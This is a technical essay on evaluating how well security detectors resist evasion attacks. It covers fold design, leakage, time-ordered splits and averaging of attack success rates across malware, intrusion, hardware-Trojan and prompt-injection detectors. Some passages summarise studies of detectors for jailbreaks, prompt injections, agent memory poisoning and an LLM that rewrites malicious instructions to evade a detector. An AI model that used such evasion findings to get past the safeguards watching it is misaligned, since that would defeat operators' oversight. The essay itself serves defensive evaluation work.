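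The attack success rate can be low only because the attack tool is easy to recognise. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, includes a classifier that identifies which attack method produced an adversarial sample. Its accuracy was 97%, and its F1 score was 1.00 for four of the eight methods. A fold detector can learn the patterns that identify a method without becoming harder to attack by other means. The study therefore limits its result to the attack types it generated.

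Recorded attacks can share other clues too. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) split 2,520 recorded attacks on AI agents into five folds and trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.91 when all attacks on the same combination of model and defence had to stay in the same fold.

Some evaluators hold back a whole kind of attack instead of a random share of the pool. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) does this for a detector of AI training runs disguised as other computing work. For each of 20 families of evasion strategy, the researchers trained the detector on the other 19 and tested it on the one left out. *EVAX* (2026), which proposes a detector of attacks on processors, also holds out one attack's samples in each fold, including from model selection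 and from the training of AM-GAN, its generative network. The average then estimates performance against a kind of attack missing from the training data, which is closer to what a defender wants to know. But the samples are still fixed in advance, and nobody has adapted them to the detector being tested.

### A fresh attack on each fold detector

An evaluator who wants the attacker to react has to wait until the fold detector exists:

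```
divide the unaltered data into k folds
for j = 1 to k:
    train f_j on every fold except j and set its threshold
    for each malicious sample x in fold j:
        search for an altered version of x that f_j misses
        record 1 for a success under the counting rule, otherwise 0
    r_j ← average of the recorded results
report the average of r_1, ..., r_k
```

This is a per-sample attack, since the search starts again for every sample. The average estimates

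$$\mathbb{E}_T\left[\text{ASR}(f_T)\right]$$

where $T$ is a random training set of the size used in the folds, $f_T$ is the detector that results from it, and $\text{ASR}(f_T)$ is the attack's success rate against that detector on new malicious samples. In words, it is the success rate to expect if someone trains a detector in this way and an attacker with the stated access then goes to work on it.

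*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, used this protocol with five folds. It introduced Sec-SVM, a linear detector that limits the weight of any single feature, so that an attacker has to change many features to get a file through. The researchers tried nine combinations of limits. For each, they attacked the malware in the validation fold with full knowledge of the detector, over a range of allowances for changed features. They chose the combination with the highest value of

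$$A + \lambda S$$

where $A$ is the detection rate without an attack and $S$ is the detection rate under attack, averaged over the allowances. Both rates apply at a false positive rate of 1%. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01, so an improvement of 50 percentage points under attack could make up for a loss of only half a point without one.

The researchers used the cross-validated result only to choose the limits. For the published results, they drew ten random splits, each with 30,000 apps for training, 30,000 for the attacker's surrogate and the rest for testing. An attacker with full knowledge had to change two features to lower an ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, and fifteen to lower Sec-SVM's that far.

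Repeated random splits are easy to mistake for folds because both methods average results across runs. In the PDF malware experiment by Biggio and colleagues, five random splits each divided 1,000 files into 500 for training and 500 for testing. Each file had a one in 32 chance of never being in a test set, so about 31 files would go untested and about as many would be tested five times. Five-fold cross-validation would test each file exactly once and train on 800 files instead of 500. Both methods otherwise estimate the same quantity, since Biggio and colleagues also ran a new attack against each new detector.

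### An attack trained on other samples

Some attacks need training of their own. A trained attack learns from one set of files which changes tend to work and then applies what it has learned to others:

```
divide the unaltered data into k folds
for j = 1 to k:
    train f_j on every fold except j
    train the attack against f_j, using malicious samples from the same folds
    apply the trained attack to the malicious samples in fold j
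    r_j ← share of them that succeed
report the average of r_1, ..., r_k
```

The average success rate across folds estimates how well an attack developed on one collection of malware works on other malware from the same source. If the evaluator also trained the attack on the scoring fold, the rate would include successes that came from memorising those files.

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) in effect carried out a single round of this protocol. Its attack is a program that learns by trial and error which changes to a Windows file get the file past a detector. The researchers withheld 200 files from the training of both the detector and the attack, and the attack succeeded on 24 of them (12%). After they retrained the detector, the same attack succeeded on 16 (8%). The attack had learned against the old detector, so the 8% doesn't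 show how well an attack trained against the new one would do.

Withholding files from both the detector and the attack is harder with folds. In the pseudocode above, the attack trains on the same files as the fold detector. The detector is likely to be unusually confident about those files, so the attack could learn the wrong things from them. The evaluator can give the detector and the attack separate parts of the training folds, but then each has less to learn from. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) had enough files to avoid this shortage, with 4,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. A validation set lets researchers choose between versions of an attack without using the test files. With five folds, they would need one in every round.

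### Samples made against a surrogate

The last protocol simulates an attacker who cannot query the real detector:

```
train a surrogate on data set aside for the attacker
divide the remaining data into k folds
alter each malicious sample so that the surrogate misses it
for j = 1 to k:
    train f_j on the unaltered samples in every fold except j
    r_j ← share of the altered samples from fold j that f_j misses
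report the average of r_1, ..., r_k
```

As with the fixed pool, the evaluator makes the adversarial samples only once, but the fold detectors never train on them. The average attack success rate estimates how often samples made against this surrogate also fool a detector trained on different data.

The choice of surrogate can affect the result more than any choice of folds. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) compared attacks on detectors in several areas of security, using a single 3:1:1 split of each dataset into training, validation and test data. On network traffic, one attack that combined several surrogates succeeded about 60% of the time against three detectors that use decision trees, but less than 10% against two that use only neural networks. Running ten folds on one of these detectors might produce ten similar rates, which would not show that the attack works so differently on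 another.

The surrogate's training data also matter. In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained five surrogates for each split, each on 100 test-set files labeled by the real detector. The attack succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge, but the surrogates may have been trained on some of the same files that the attacker altered. Real attackers also have their own malware to experiment with, but any overlap gives the attacker an advantage that the Android study ruled out by setting aside separate apps for the surrogate.

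A single set of results can mix two protocols. *R-HTDetector* (2022) tests detectors of hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip's design. The detector takes a netlist, a list of the design's components and the connections between them, and labels each connection, or net, as normal or part of a Trojan. One of the two benchmarks has 14 netlists, and the evaluators ran 14 rounds, each time training on 13 netlists and testing on the remaining one. They compared an ordinary detector with one hardened by training on adversarial samples. For both detectors, the attacker made the adversarial samples against the ordinary one.

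The ordinary detector faces a fresh attack, provided that each round's samples target that round's detector, but the hardened detector faces the same samples, which were made against a surrogate. The comparison therefore favours the hardened detector, because the attacker never works on it directly. A fresh attack on both would show how much of its advantage remains. The folds also have a weakness. According to *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026), leaving out one netlist may leave another version of the same circuit in the training data.

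### Averaging the rates or pooling the counts

All four protocols end by averaging the fold rates. An evaluator could instead add up the successes from every fold and divide by the total number of attacked samples. Suppose 4 of 40 attacks succeed in one fold and 5 of 10 in another. The fold rates of 10% and 50% average to 30%. Pooling the counts gives 9 of 50, or 18%.

If fold $j$ has $n_j$ attacked samples and a success rate of $r_j$, the two results are related by

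$$\text{pooled rate} = \text{average rate} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_j, r_j)}{\bar{n}}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of attacked samples per fold and Cov is the covariance across the folds, which is negative when folds with more attacked samples have lower rates. In the example it is −3 and $\bar{n}$ is 25, which accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points. The two results agree when all folds have the same number of attacked samples.

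Folds of equal size don't guarantee this. Suppose each fold in the example holds 50 malicious files, but one fold detector caught 40 of them before the attack and the other only 10. An evaluator who divides by the number of detected files then gets denominators of 40 and 10. If the evaluator instead counts every malicious file that the detectors miss after the attack, both denominators are 50. The first detector misses 14 files and the second 45, so averaging and pooling both give 59%. If a fold detector catches nothing before the attack, its rate among detected files is undefined, and the average can't include it.

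Averaging gives each fold's detector equal weight, so it suits estimating how a newly trained detector will do. Pooling describes the attacked files as a group, because every attacked sample has equal weight. The choice matters most when folds follow natural groups of different sizes. The second benchmark in *R-HTDetector* has only 86 Trojan nets in 15 netlists. An average over netlists would give one with two Trojan nets as much weight as one with twenty, and a single net in the smaller one would change the average by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for any net in a pooled rate.

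Pooling raw scores is riskier than pooling counts because the fold detectors may score on different scales, and an AUROC from pooled scores includes comparisons between malicious samples scored by one detector and benign samples scored by another. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* plots the pooled curve alongside the five individual curves, so readers can check whether the folds agree.

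### The detector that the attacker faces

The attacker usually faces a detector retrained on all the data, not one of the k fold detectors. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against eight of ten fold detectors and 40% of the time against the other two, for an average of 12%. The success rate against the deployed detector might be close to 5% or close to 40%, and the attacker can take as long as necessary to find out which. The 12% average accurately describes the training procedure but could be far from the deployed detector's rate.

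The spread of the fold rates is a warning sign, but it is hard to interpret because each fold detector has its own test samples. The two rates of 40% could come from weak detectors or from malware that is easy to disguise. The evaluator can find out by attacking all ten detectors with the same extra set of malware, which takes ten times as many searches as attacking one detector with that set.

The deployed detector is hard to test directly because it was trained on all the data, and an attack on its training samples could look weaker than it is. The average attack success rate across the folds does not apply to the deployed detector if the designer sets its threshold differently from those of the fold detectors.

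### Folds or a single held-out set

With a single held-out set, the evaluator can attack the same detector that will go into service, as long as nobody retrains it afterwards, but the held-out samples are never used to train it. With folds, the evaluator can test on every malicious sample and still train the final detector on all of them. But the attacks then run against the fold detectors, each trained on less data than the final one (80% of it with five folds, 90% with ten). Training on less data usually makes a detector less accurate on ordinary samples, but it could raise or lower the attack success rate, particularly if the evaluator counts only the samples the detector caught before the attack.

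Folds also cost more. The following figures are for 1,000 malicious samples, where a search means looking for a successful alteration of one sample:

| Protocol | One detector design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pool or surrogate, five folds | 1,000 searches | 1,000 searches |
| Fresh attack, five folds | 1,000 searches | 10,000 searches |
| Fresh attack, one fifth held out | 200 searches | 2,000 searches |
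| Trained attack, five folds | 5 attack trainings | 50 attack trainings |
| Trained attack, one fifth held out | 1 attack training | 10 attack trainings |

A fresh attack requires the same number of searches regardless of the number of folds, k, because it targets each sample once. A trained attack takes more computation with each additional fold. The fixed pool and the surrogate take little computation because the evaluator can reuse the altered samples for every new design, but for the same reason they can't show how an attacker would respond to that design.

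A single search can take a lot of computation. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), a large language model rewrites each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the result of each attempt as feedback. The researchers didn't use folds. They trained their basic detector four times with different random seeds, averaged the attack success rate over three groups of tasks, and then averaged over the seeds. They also trained three detectors for each of nine settings of adversarial training, 27 in all. Averaging over seeds also describes a training procedure, but it covers only the randomness of training, not the effect of using different training data.

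One held-out set is enough to reveal a large weakness. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.979 and 0.995 on held-out data for its phishing detectors, but the median cost of evading them was 2, on a scale where the lowest cost of changing a single feature is 1. More folds would hardly have changed the conclusion that these detectors are easy to evade.

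The case for folds is strongest when malicious samples are so scarce that a held-out fifth would contain at most a few dozen. With 86 Trojan nets, a fifth is about 17, so each one would change the measured attack success rate by almost six percentage points. With thousands of malicious files, using a held-out set takes less computation and tests the finished detector. An evaluator with a moderate supply can do both, as the Android study did, by running the attack inside the folds to choose the detector's settings and then attacking the finished detector on samples that played no part in the choice.

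## Dividing the data into folds

The scored samples should be new to the detector, whether an evaluator uses five folds or one held-out set. Random division guarantees only that the detector never trained on those exact samples. It may still have trained on closely related ones, such as another altered version of the same file or other prompts from the same collection. The detector can then flag a scored sample because of features it shares with the training samples, which usually makes the measured attack success rate too low.

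The remedy is to divide groups of related samples instead of single samples:

```
give every sample a group label, such as its source, dataset or attack
divide the groups into k folds
for j = 1 to k:
    train f_j on the samples from every group outside fold j
    attack the malicious samples in fold j
    r_j ← share of them that succeed
report the average of r_1, ..., r_k
```

The code is easy. Deciding which samples count as related is harder, and each answer changes what the average estimates.

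### Variants and near-duplicates

Evaluators often make several adversarial samples from one source sample. Suppose they make two from each source and shuffle them all into five folds. When one variant is in the scoring fold, the other is in the training data about 80% of the time. With three variants per source, at least one of the other two is in the training data about 96% of the time. Using more folds makes this worse. With ten folds, the figure for two variants rises to 90%.

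A detector that trains on one variant of a file can learn that file's content, such as an unusual string of text, and catch its other variants however they were altered. This lowers the attack success rate without making the detector better against new files. Keeping each source file and all its variants in one fold removes the problem. A fresh attack on each fold's detector does this automatically, because the variants are created only after their source is assigned to the scoring fold. With a fixed pool or a surrogate, the evaluator has to track which source each variant came from.

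A benign relative in the training data can raise the measured attack success rate instead of lowering it. Suppose an attacker hides malicious code in a legitimate app, and the training data contains the original app. The detector may learn to treat the app's content as a sign that a file is benign, so it misses more of the altered versions. The group should therefore include the benign original too.

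Splitting the data by date doesn't help if the attack then starts from training samples. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot trained a malware classifier on Windows files dated up to September 2019 and kept files from November 2019 as new data. But they calculated the attack success rate by altering the malware in the training set. The classifier had been trained on every original, which probably made the attack harder. However, a successful sample also had to get past a second detector that looks for files unlike the training data, and altered training files are more likely to pass it. The rate could therefore be too high or too low for new malware. Yang and colleagues wanted to compare attacks, and this problem affects their comparison less than it affects the rates themselves.

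Near-duplicates cause the same trouble as variants, but no label connects them. In an extreme case, 30% of the attacked samples have one duplicate each, and the detector catches every sample whose duplicate it trained on. With five random folds, 24% of the attacked samples would have their duplicate in the training data and be caught, so a success rate of 20% on new files would be measured as 15.2%. Benign duplicates also lower the measured success rate, though less directly. They make false alarms look rarer than they are, so the evaluator can set a lower threshold, at which fewer attacks succeed.

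### Samples from one dataset

Individual collections of malicious prompts are often small or narrow, so researchers merge several. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how merging affects cross-validation. Its benchmark combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI system reads. The benign prompts range from general-knowledge questions to emails from the company Enron.

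Fomin's main detector applies logistic regression to the internal values (activations) that a language model has computed by the end of the user's message. Fomin evaluated it with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-dataset-out folds. In the second method, the detector is tested on each dataset after training on all the others. Two datasets about password extraction count as one, which leaves 17 folds.

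| Language model | AUROC, five random folds | AUROC, datasets held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUROCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points.) A conventional held-out test set didn't reveal the problem either, because its prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The AUROC for Llama on that set was 0.997.

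Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. In those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label, so a detector can score well by learning, for example, that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18. That classifier used Llama's activations split into more interpretable features. With the raw activations, which the main detector uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

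So the detector could identify the datasets, but this doesn't prove that it relied on that ability. When Fomin removed 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that such features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that best distinguish them, changed the accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap either, since holding out each of five datasets with a genuine mixture of classes lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average.

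Part of the AUROC gap may come from pooling the scores of 17 different detectors, which Fomin did because a fold with only one class has no AUROC. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, which suggests the scores weren't on a common scale. But AUROC also fell as low as 0.655 within single datasets that contained both classes, so the detectors did have trouble ranking prompts from some unfamiliar datasets.

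Even these folds don't separate all related prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them benign. Holding out one dataset therefore leaves copies of some of its prompts in the training data. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap.

### What the gap implies for a success rate

Fomin's experiment measures detection when the data shift. The malicious prompts were written to manipulate chatbots and AI agents, and no one adapted them to evade the detector. Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

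An AUROC doesn't translate directly into a miss rate. At 0.996, the detector ranks 0.4% of malicious–benign pairs the wrong way round, and at 0.912 it does so for 8.8%. Mosscap, the password-extraction dataset, allows a more direct comparison because all its prompts are malicious. The detector caught 99.5% of them after training on other Mosscap prompts, but only 79.4% when the whole dataset was held out of training. The miss rate was about 41 times as high in the second case (20.6% compared with 0.5%), although the two figures come from different samples of Mosscap prompts.

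The earlier formula, $m + (1-m)a$, turns these miss rates, $m$, into total miss rates under attack. Suppose an attack gets 12% of the detected Mosscap prompts past the detector ($a$ = 12%):

- With $m$ = 0.5%, the detector misses 12.4% in total.
- With $m$ = 20.6%, it misses 30.1%.

An evaluator who reported only the success rate among detected prompts would give 12% in both cases. That rate might also change on an unfamiliar dataset. It could rise if the detector is less confident about the prompts it still catches, which would make them easier to disguise, or fall if the detector catches only the most blatant prompts, which are harder to disguise. Evaluators can find out only by running the attack on the held-out folds.

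The 12.4% and 30.1% figures also leave out false alarms. At the threshold used for the 79.4% figure, the detector wrongly flagged 6.8% of the prompts in the held-out benign-only datasets. Raising the threshold to cut this false-alarm rate to 3% lowered detection of the password-extraction prompts to 54.1%, and cutting it to 0.4% lowered detection to 11.5%. An operator who could tolerate only a 0.4% false-alarm rate would miss 88.5% of these prompts even if nobody tried to evade the detector.

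Leave-one-dataset-out folds make the threshold awkward to set. A fold with only malicious prompts has no benign ones for measuring false alarms, so the threshold has to come from other datasets. Five of Fomin's 17 folds have only benign prompts, so only the other 12 could contribute to an average attack success rate.

### Samples from one attack family

Attacks form families because malware authors reuse their own code and prompt attackers reuse one another's techniques. A detector trained on one member of a family can learn the family's common features and recognise the rest. Random folds split families between the training and test data, so the measured attack success rate is lower than it would be for a new family. Leave-one-attack-out folds remove the detector's advantage by keeping every sample of one attack out of training.

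Folds need careful design when different attacks share steps, as they do in *EVAX* (2022). Its detector monitors events inside a processor, such as cancelled instructions, for signs of attacks like Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the processor's shortcuts to steal data. These attacks first obtain secret data and then transmit it to the attacker. Different attacks often use the same transmission method, so a detector could recognise a new attack just from a transmission phase it had already seen in training. The researchers therefore removed the transmission phase of such attacks from the scoring folds.

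However, they used the same 145 measurements in every fold and changed only the weights. The held-out attack could therefore have influenced which measurements the detector used. The next section discusses this form of leakage.

Several attacks were easy to catch even when held out of the training data. The detector recognised 98% of samples from Medusa, an attack related to Meltdown, and 99% from DRAMA. But three other attacks (MicroScope, Leaky Buddies and SMotherSpectre) leaked data before the detector raised an alarm. Once the researchers added samples of those three to the training data, it detected them with 99.0% to 99.7% accuracy. Random folds would have shown only this accuracy and missed the late alarms. An average over the held-out attacks also hides the late alarms, because it combines attacks that the detector nearly always catches with attacks that it catches too late.

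The result also depends on how broadly the evaluator defines an attack. The *EVAX* data include four versions of Spectre. If each is a separate group, the detector trains on three and is tested on the fourth. Grouping all four together would be a stricter test, because the detector would be tested on Spectre without having trained on any version of it.

Fomin compared holding out single datasets of prompts with holding out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% under the stricter split, because two datasets in that category are very similar and holding out only one had left the other in the training data. Accuracy on jailbreaks and prompt injections changed by at most one percentage point, although it rose by 9.9 points on one dataset of injected emails when the other injection datasets were also held out. A stricter split usually lowers measured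 performance, but not for every dataset.

### Samples from different dates

Random folds also let a detector train on malware newer than the malware it is scored on, an advantage no deployed detector has. If the data cover 2014 to 2016, a detector scored on malware from early 2015 will have trained on malware from late 2016, including later members of the same families.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malware. It tested two well-known detectors: Drebin, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls system functions. In the time-ordered test, both detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and scored on apps from 2015 and 2016. An extended version, also called *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), repeated the experiment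 with 259,230 apps and four years of test data. It replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

| Experiment | F1 score, ten random folds | F1 score, time-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, two test years | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, two test years | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin, four test years | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, four test years | 0.84 | 0.36 |

These detectors and malware samples are old, and none of the experiments included an evasion attack. Even so, Drebin missed 52% of the malware and MaMaDroid missed 80%, averaged over the two test years. Ordinary change over time can therefore make a detector miss much of the malware, even when no one is trying to evade that detector in particular.

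Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

1. Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
2. Benign and malicious samples must come from the same period.
3. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware.

The second condition prevents the detector from learning to tell old apps from new ones. If all the malware is older than the benign apps, a call to a system function introduced between the two periods looks like a sign that an app is benign. An attacker could exploit this by adding such a call, so breaking the condition can make the attack success rate too high as well as too low. The third condition matters for the F1 score, which depends on the share of malware in the test data. It has no direct effect on the attack success rate at a fixed threshold, because that rate is computed only from malicious samples.

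Ordinary k-fold cross-validation can't meet the first condition, since at most one of the folds can come after all the others. The evaluator can instead train on 2014 and test on each later month, or move the boundary forward and retrain every month. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the monthly results as the area under time:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

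Here $s_k$ is the result in month $k$ and $N$ is the number of months. The formula averages the monthly results, giving the first and last months half weight. It also works for monthly attack success rates, but the monthly values are worth reporting too, because an average of 30% could mean a steady 30% or a rise from 5% to 55%, and an operator would respond differently to each.

When the test includes an attacker, the date limit applies only to the detector. A real attacker can study a detector after its release and copy material from files that didn't exist when the detector was trained. Limiting the attacker to older material could make the measured success rate too low.

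Kan and colleagues later found much less change over time in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that both met the three conditions and covered the same years. All five detectors scored consistently higher on one dataset than on the other. In the harder dataset, new malware families steadily replaced those in the training data, while the other showed no such trend.

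A time-ordered split can mislead partly because an app has several dates. Pendlebury and colleagues used the date recorded in the app's code. They checked 25,000 apps and found that this date always matched the date of first submission to the scanning service VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues consider the recorded date unreliable because attackers can change it and newer development tools remove it by default. They also warn that a single dividing date may by chance produce an easy test, which they call temporal luck.

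*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found that a fixed Windows malware detector can get worse over time with little change in its AUROC. The researchers trained a detector on three months of files and tested it on each later month of a 14-month dataset. The AUROC never fell below 0.9986, but the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1% produced rates of 0.35% and 0.62% in two of the months. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught between 70% and 96% of samples from these families, compared with 97% to 99% for known families.

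### When attackers reuse known material

One objection to strict splits is that much of what a detector faces is not new. Industry partners told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared. Kan and colleagues note that antivirus companies may test whether a new model still catches older threats, and suggest relaxing the first condition for that purpose. However, both versions of *TESSERACT* caution that success on past malware can mislead, because a detector trained on one variant will probably recognise the others.

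A strict split answers a narrower question than how much malware will get through. If a share $u$ of incoming malware belongs to new families, the overall miss rate is

$$(1-u)\,m_{\text{known}} + u\,m_{\text{new}}$$

If $u$ is 18%, the highest monthly share in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, and the detector misses 2% of samples from known families and 20% from new ones, then it misses 5.2% overall. Random folds would give an estimate close to 2%, and folds that held out whole families would give 20%. Neither is a good estimate for that month. The same formula applies to attack success rates if the evaluator measures them separately for known and new families.

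Strict splits can also underestimate how well a detector performs when its operator keeps it up to date. In the four-year test by Kan and colleagues, monthly retraining raised the average F1 score from 0.50 to 0.79 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.82 for DeepDrebin. That required labels for all 201,490 test apps. Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps with the least certain predictions still raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.65.

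Leave-one-dataset-out folds can overestimate or underestimate a detector's robustness. Fomin points out that datasets built by similar methods make the test too easy, while datasets that don't resemble real traffic may make it too hard or too easy. A dataset reflects how researchers collected it, and an attacker's next prompts could resemble a dataset the detector was trained on more than any held-out dataset does.

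The weak point of the mixture formula is $u$, because past data show only how often attackers used new attacks when they had no particular reason to avoid old ones. If a detector reliably catches the known families, attackers who notice will stop using them. Against the detector in *EVAX*, they could switch to one of the three attacks that got through and keep using it until the operator retrained the detector.

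## Tuning on the samples used for scoring

An attack success rate can be biased even with careful folds if the evaluator uses the scoring fold to make choices, as *EVAX* may have done when choosing its detector's measurements. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the scoring data reaches a step that should not have seen it. In ordinary machine learning, leakage nearly always makes a model look too good. When an attacker is involved, leakage favours whichever side was tuned on the scored samples, so it can make a detector look either more or less robust than it is.

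### Per-sample and trained attacks

A per-sample attack works on each file in the scoring fold until the file gets past the detector or the attempts run out. Although this uses test samples before scoring, it isn't leakage if the assumed attacker has the same access. Real attackers own the files they want to get past the detector and can keep working on each one. An attacker with a new file would start a new search, so the success rate on the scoring fold is a fair estimate of the success rate on new files.

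The attack success rate still depends on how much access to the detector the attacker is assumed to have. If the search submits each file 1,000 times, but the real service blocks customers after ten suspicious submissions, the measured rate will be too high for that service. Dividing the data differently would not fix this, because the mistake is in the description of the attacker.

The evaluator must not train an attack on the scored samples, since it could memorise them. No information has passed between scored samples if the attack would alter each one in the same way with all the others deleted. A per-sample attack passes this test only if the evaluator fixed its shared settings in advance, such as the number of queries or the list of permitted changes. An evaluator who adjusts those settings after seeing the results on the scored fold has in effect trained the attack on it.

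An attack can succeed far more often on the samples it was tuned on than on new ones. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, attacked a random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees. They trained a surrogate neural network to imitate the forest and used it to choose which features to add to each malware sample. The forest detected 93.52% of the altered training samples and 90.96% of the altered test samples. After Hu and Tan repeatedly retrained the surrogate on the altered training samples, detection fell to 46.18% on the training samples but only to 90.12% on the test samples.

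An evaluator who scored this attack on its own training samples would conclude that more than half of the malware gets through. Less than a tenth of new samples got through, and the forest had already missed about 5% before any attack. The higher figure is correct only for an attacker who needs just those training samples to pass.

### Sharing training data with the detector

MalGAN, the main attack in the same paper, is also trained, but it works on new samples. It represents each program by 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. A neural network called the generator takes these features and some random numbers, and proposes function calls to add. It never removes any, because that could break the program. A surrogate learns to imitate the real detector's verdicts, and the generator learns to lower the surrogate's scores.

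Hu and Tan tested whether MalGAN benefits from sharing its training data with the detector. They had 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and set aside 20% for testing. In one experiment, MalGAN and the detector both trained on the remaining 80%. In the other, each had its own 40%. The researchers stopped MalGAN's training at the point where it did best on a validation set, so the test samples had no influence on that choice.

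The detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the unaltered test malware. Their detection rates on the altered malware were as follows:

| Detector | Shared data, training samples | Shared data, test samples | Separate data, training samples | Separate data, test samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.20% | 0.19% | 0.71% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
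| Decision tree | 0.16% | 0.16% | 2.18% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Vote of all five | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Sharing data made little difference. The largest change was for the decision tree, which missed 99.84% of the altered test malware with shared data and 97.89% with separate data. The rates for training and test samples were also nearly identical, so MalGAN hadn't just memorised its training samples.

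The experiment provides less evidence about weaker attacks. MalGAN succeeded so often that sharing data could hardly have raised its success rate, but it could raise the rate of an attack that succeeds 30% of the time by much more. The separate split also halved the training data on each side, which may account for some of the small difference. Hu and Tan expect real cases to fall between their two experiments, since attackers and antivirus companies collect partly overlapping data from public sources.

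### Choosing the best of several settings

Evaluators often run an attack with several settings and report the highest success rate. Even if all the settings are equally good, that rate will tend to be too high, because the top-scoring setting is usually one that happened to do well on the samples it was tested on.

Suppose an attack has 20 possible settings, each with a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator tests each on its own 100 samples. The standard error of each observed rate is

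$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} = 4.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best observed rate will therefore be about 30 + 1.87 × 4.6 = 38.6%. The winning setting's expected rate on new samples would still be 30%.

For $K$ equally good settings with a true rate $p$, each tested on $n$ samples of its own, the expected best rate is approximately

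$$p + c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. With a true rate of 30%, this gives:

| Settings tried | $c_K$ | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 35.3% | 31.7% | 30.5% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 38.6% | 32.7% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 41.5% | 33.6% | 31.1% |

The number of samples matters more than the number of settings. Trying 100 settings instead of 20 adds about three points with 100 samples, while using 1,000 samples instead of 100 removes about six.

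Averaging over folds doesn't remove the effect. If the evaluator chooses a single setting by its average over all the folds, $n$ is the total number of attacked samples. The effect is much larger if the evaluator chooses the best setting separately for each scoring fold. With five folds of 20 attacked samples each, the average of the five best rates would be about 50%, because each fold's rate comes from whichever setting happened to do best on those 20 samples.

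The inflation is smaller when one setting really is better. If one of the 20 had a true rate of 45% and the others 30%, it would be chosen nearly nine times out of ten, and the reported rate would exceed the chosen setting's true rate by only about two points on average.

### Settings scored on the same samples

Evaluators usually test every setting on the same samples, which reduces the inflation. Some malware is easy to disguise under any setting. If a fold happens to contain a lot of it, all 20 observed rates rise together and no setting gains an advantage. Only samples on which the settings give different results affect which setting scores highest.

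If $d$ is the share of samples on which two equally good settings give different results, the inflation is approximately

$$c_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Two independent settings with a true rate of 30% would differ on 42% of samples, which gives the same inflation as before, 8.6 points. If each pair of settings differs on only 10% of samples, the inflation is 4.2 points, and the expected best rate falls from 38.6% to 34.2%. The formula assumes that every pair differs equally often. It covers only the inflation from choosing the setting with the highest rate, and a fold full of easy malware would still make all the rates too high.

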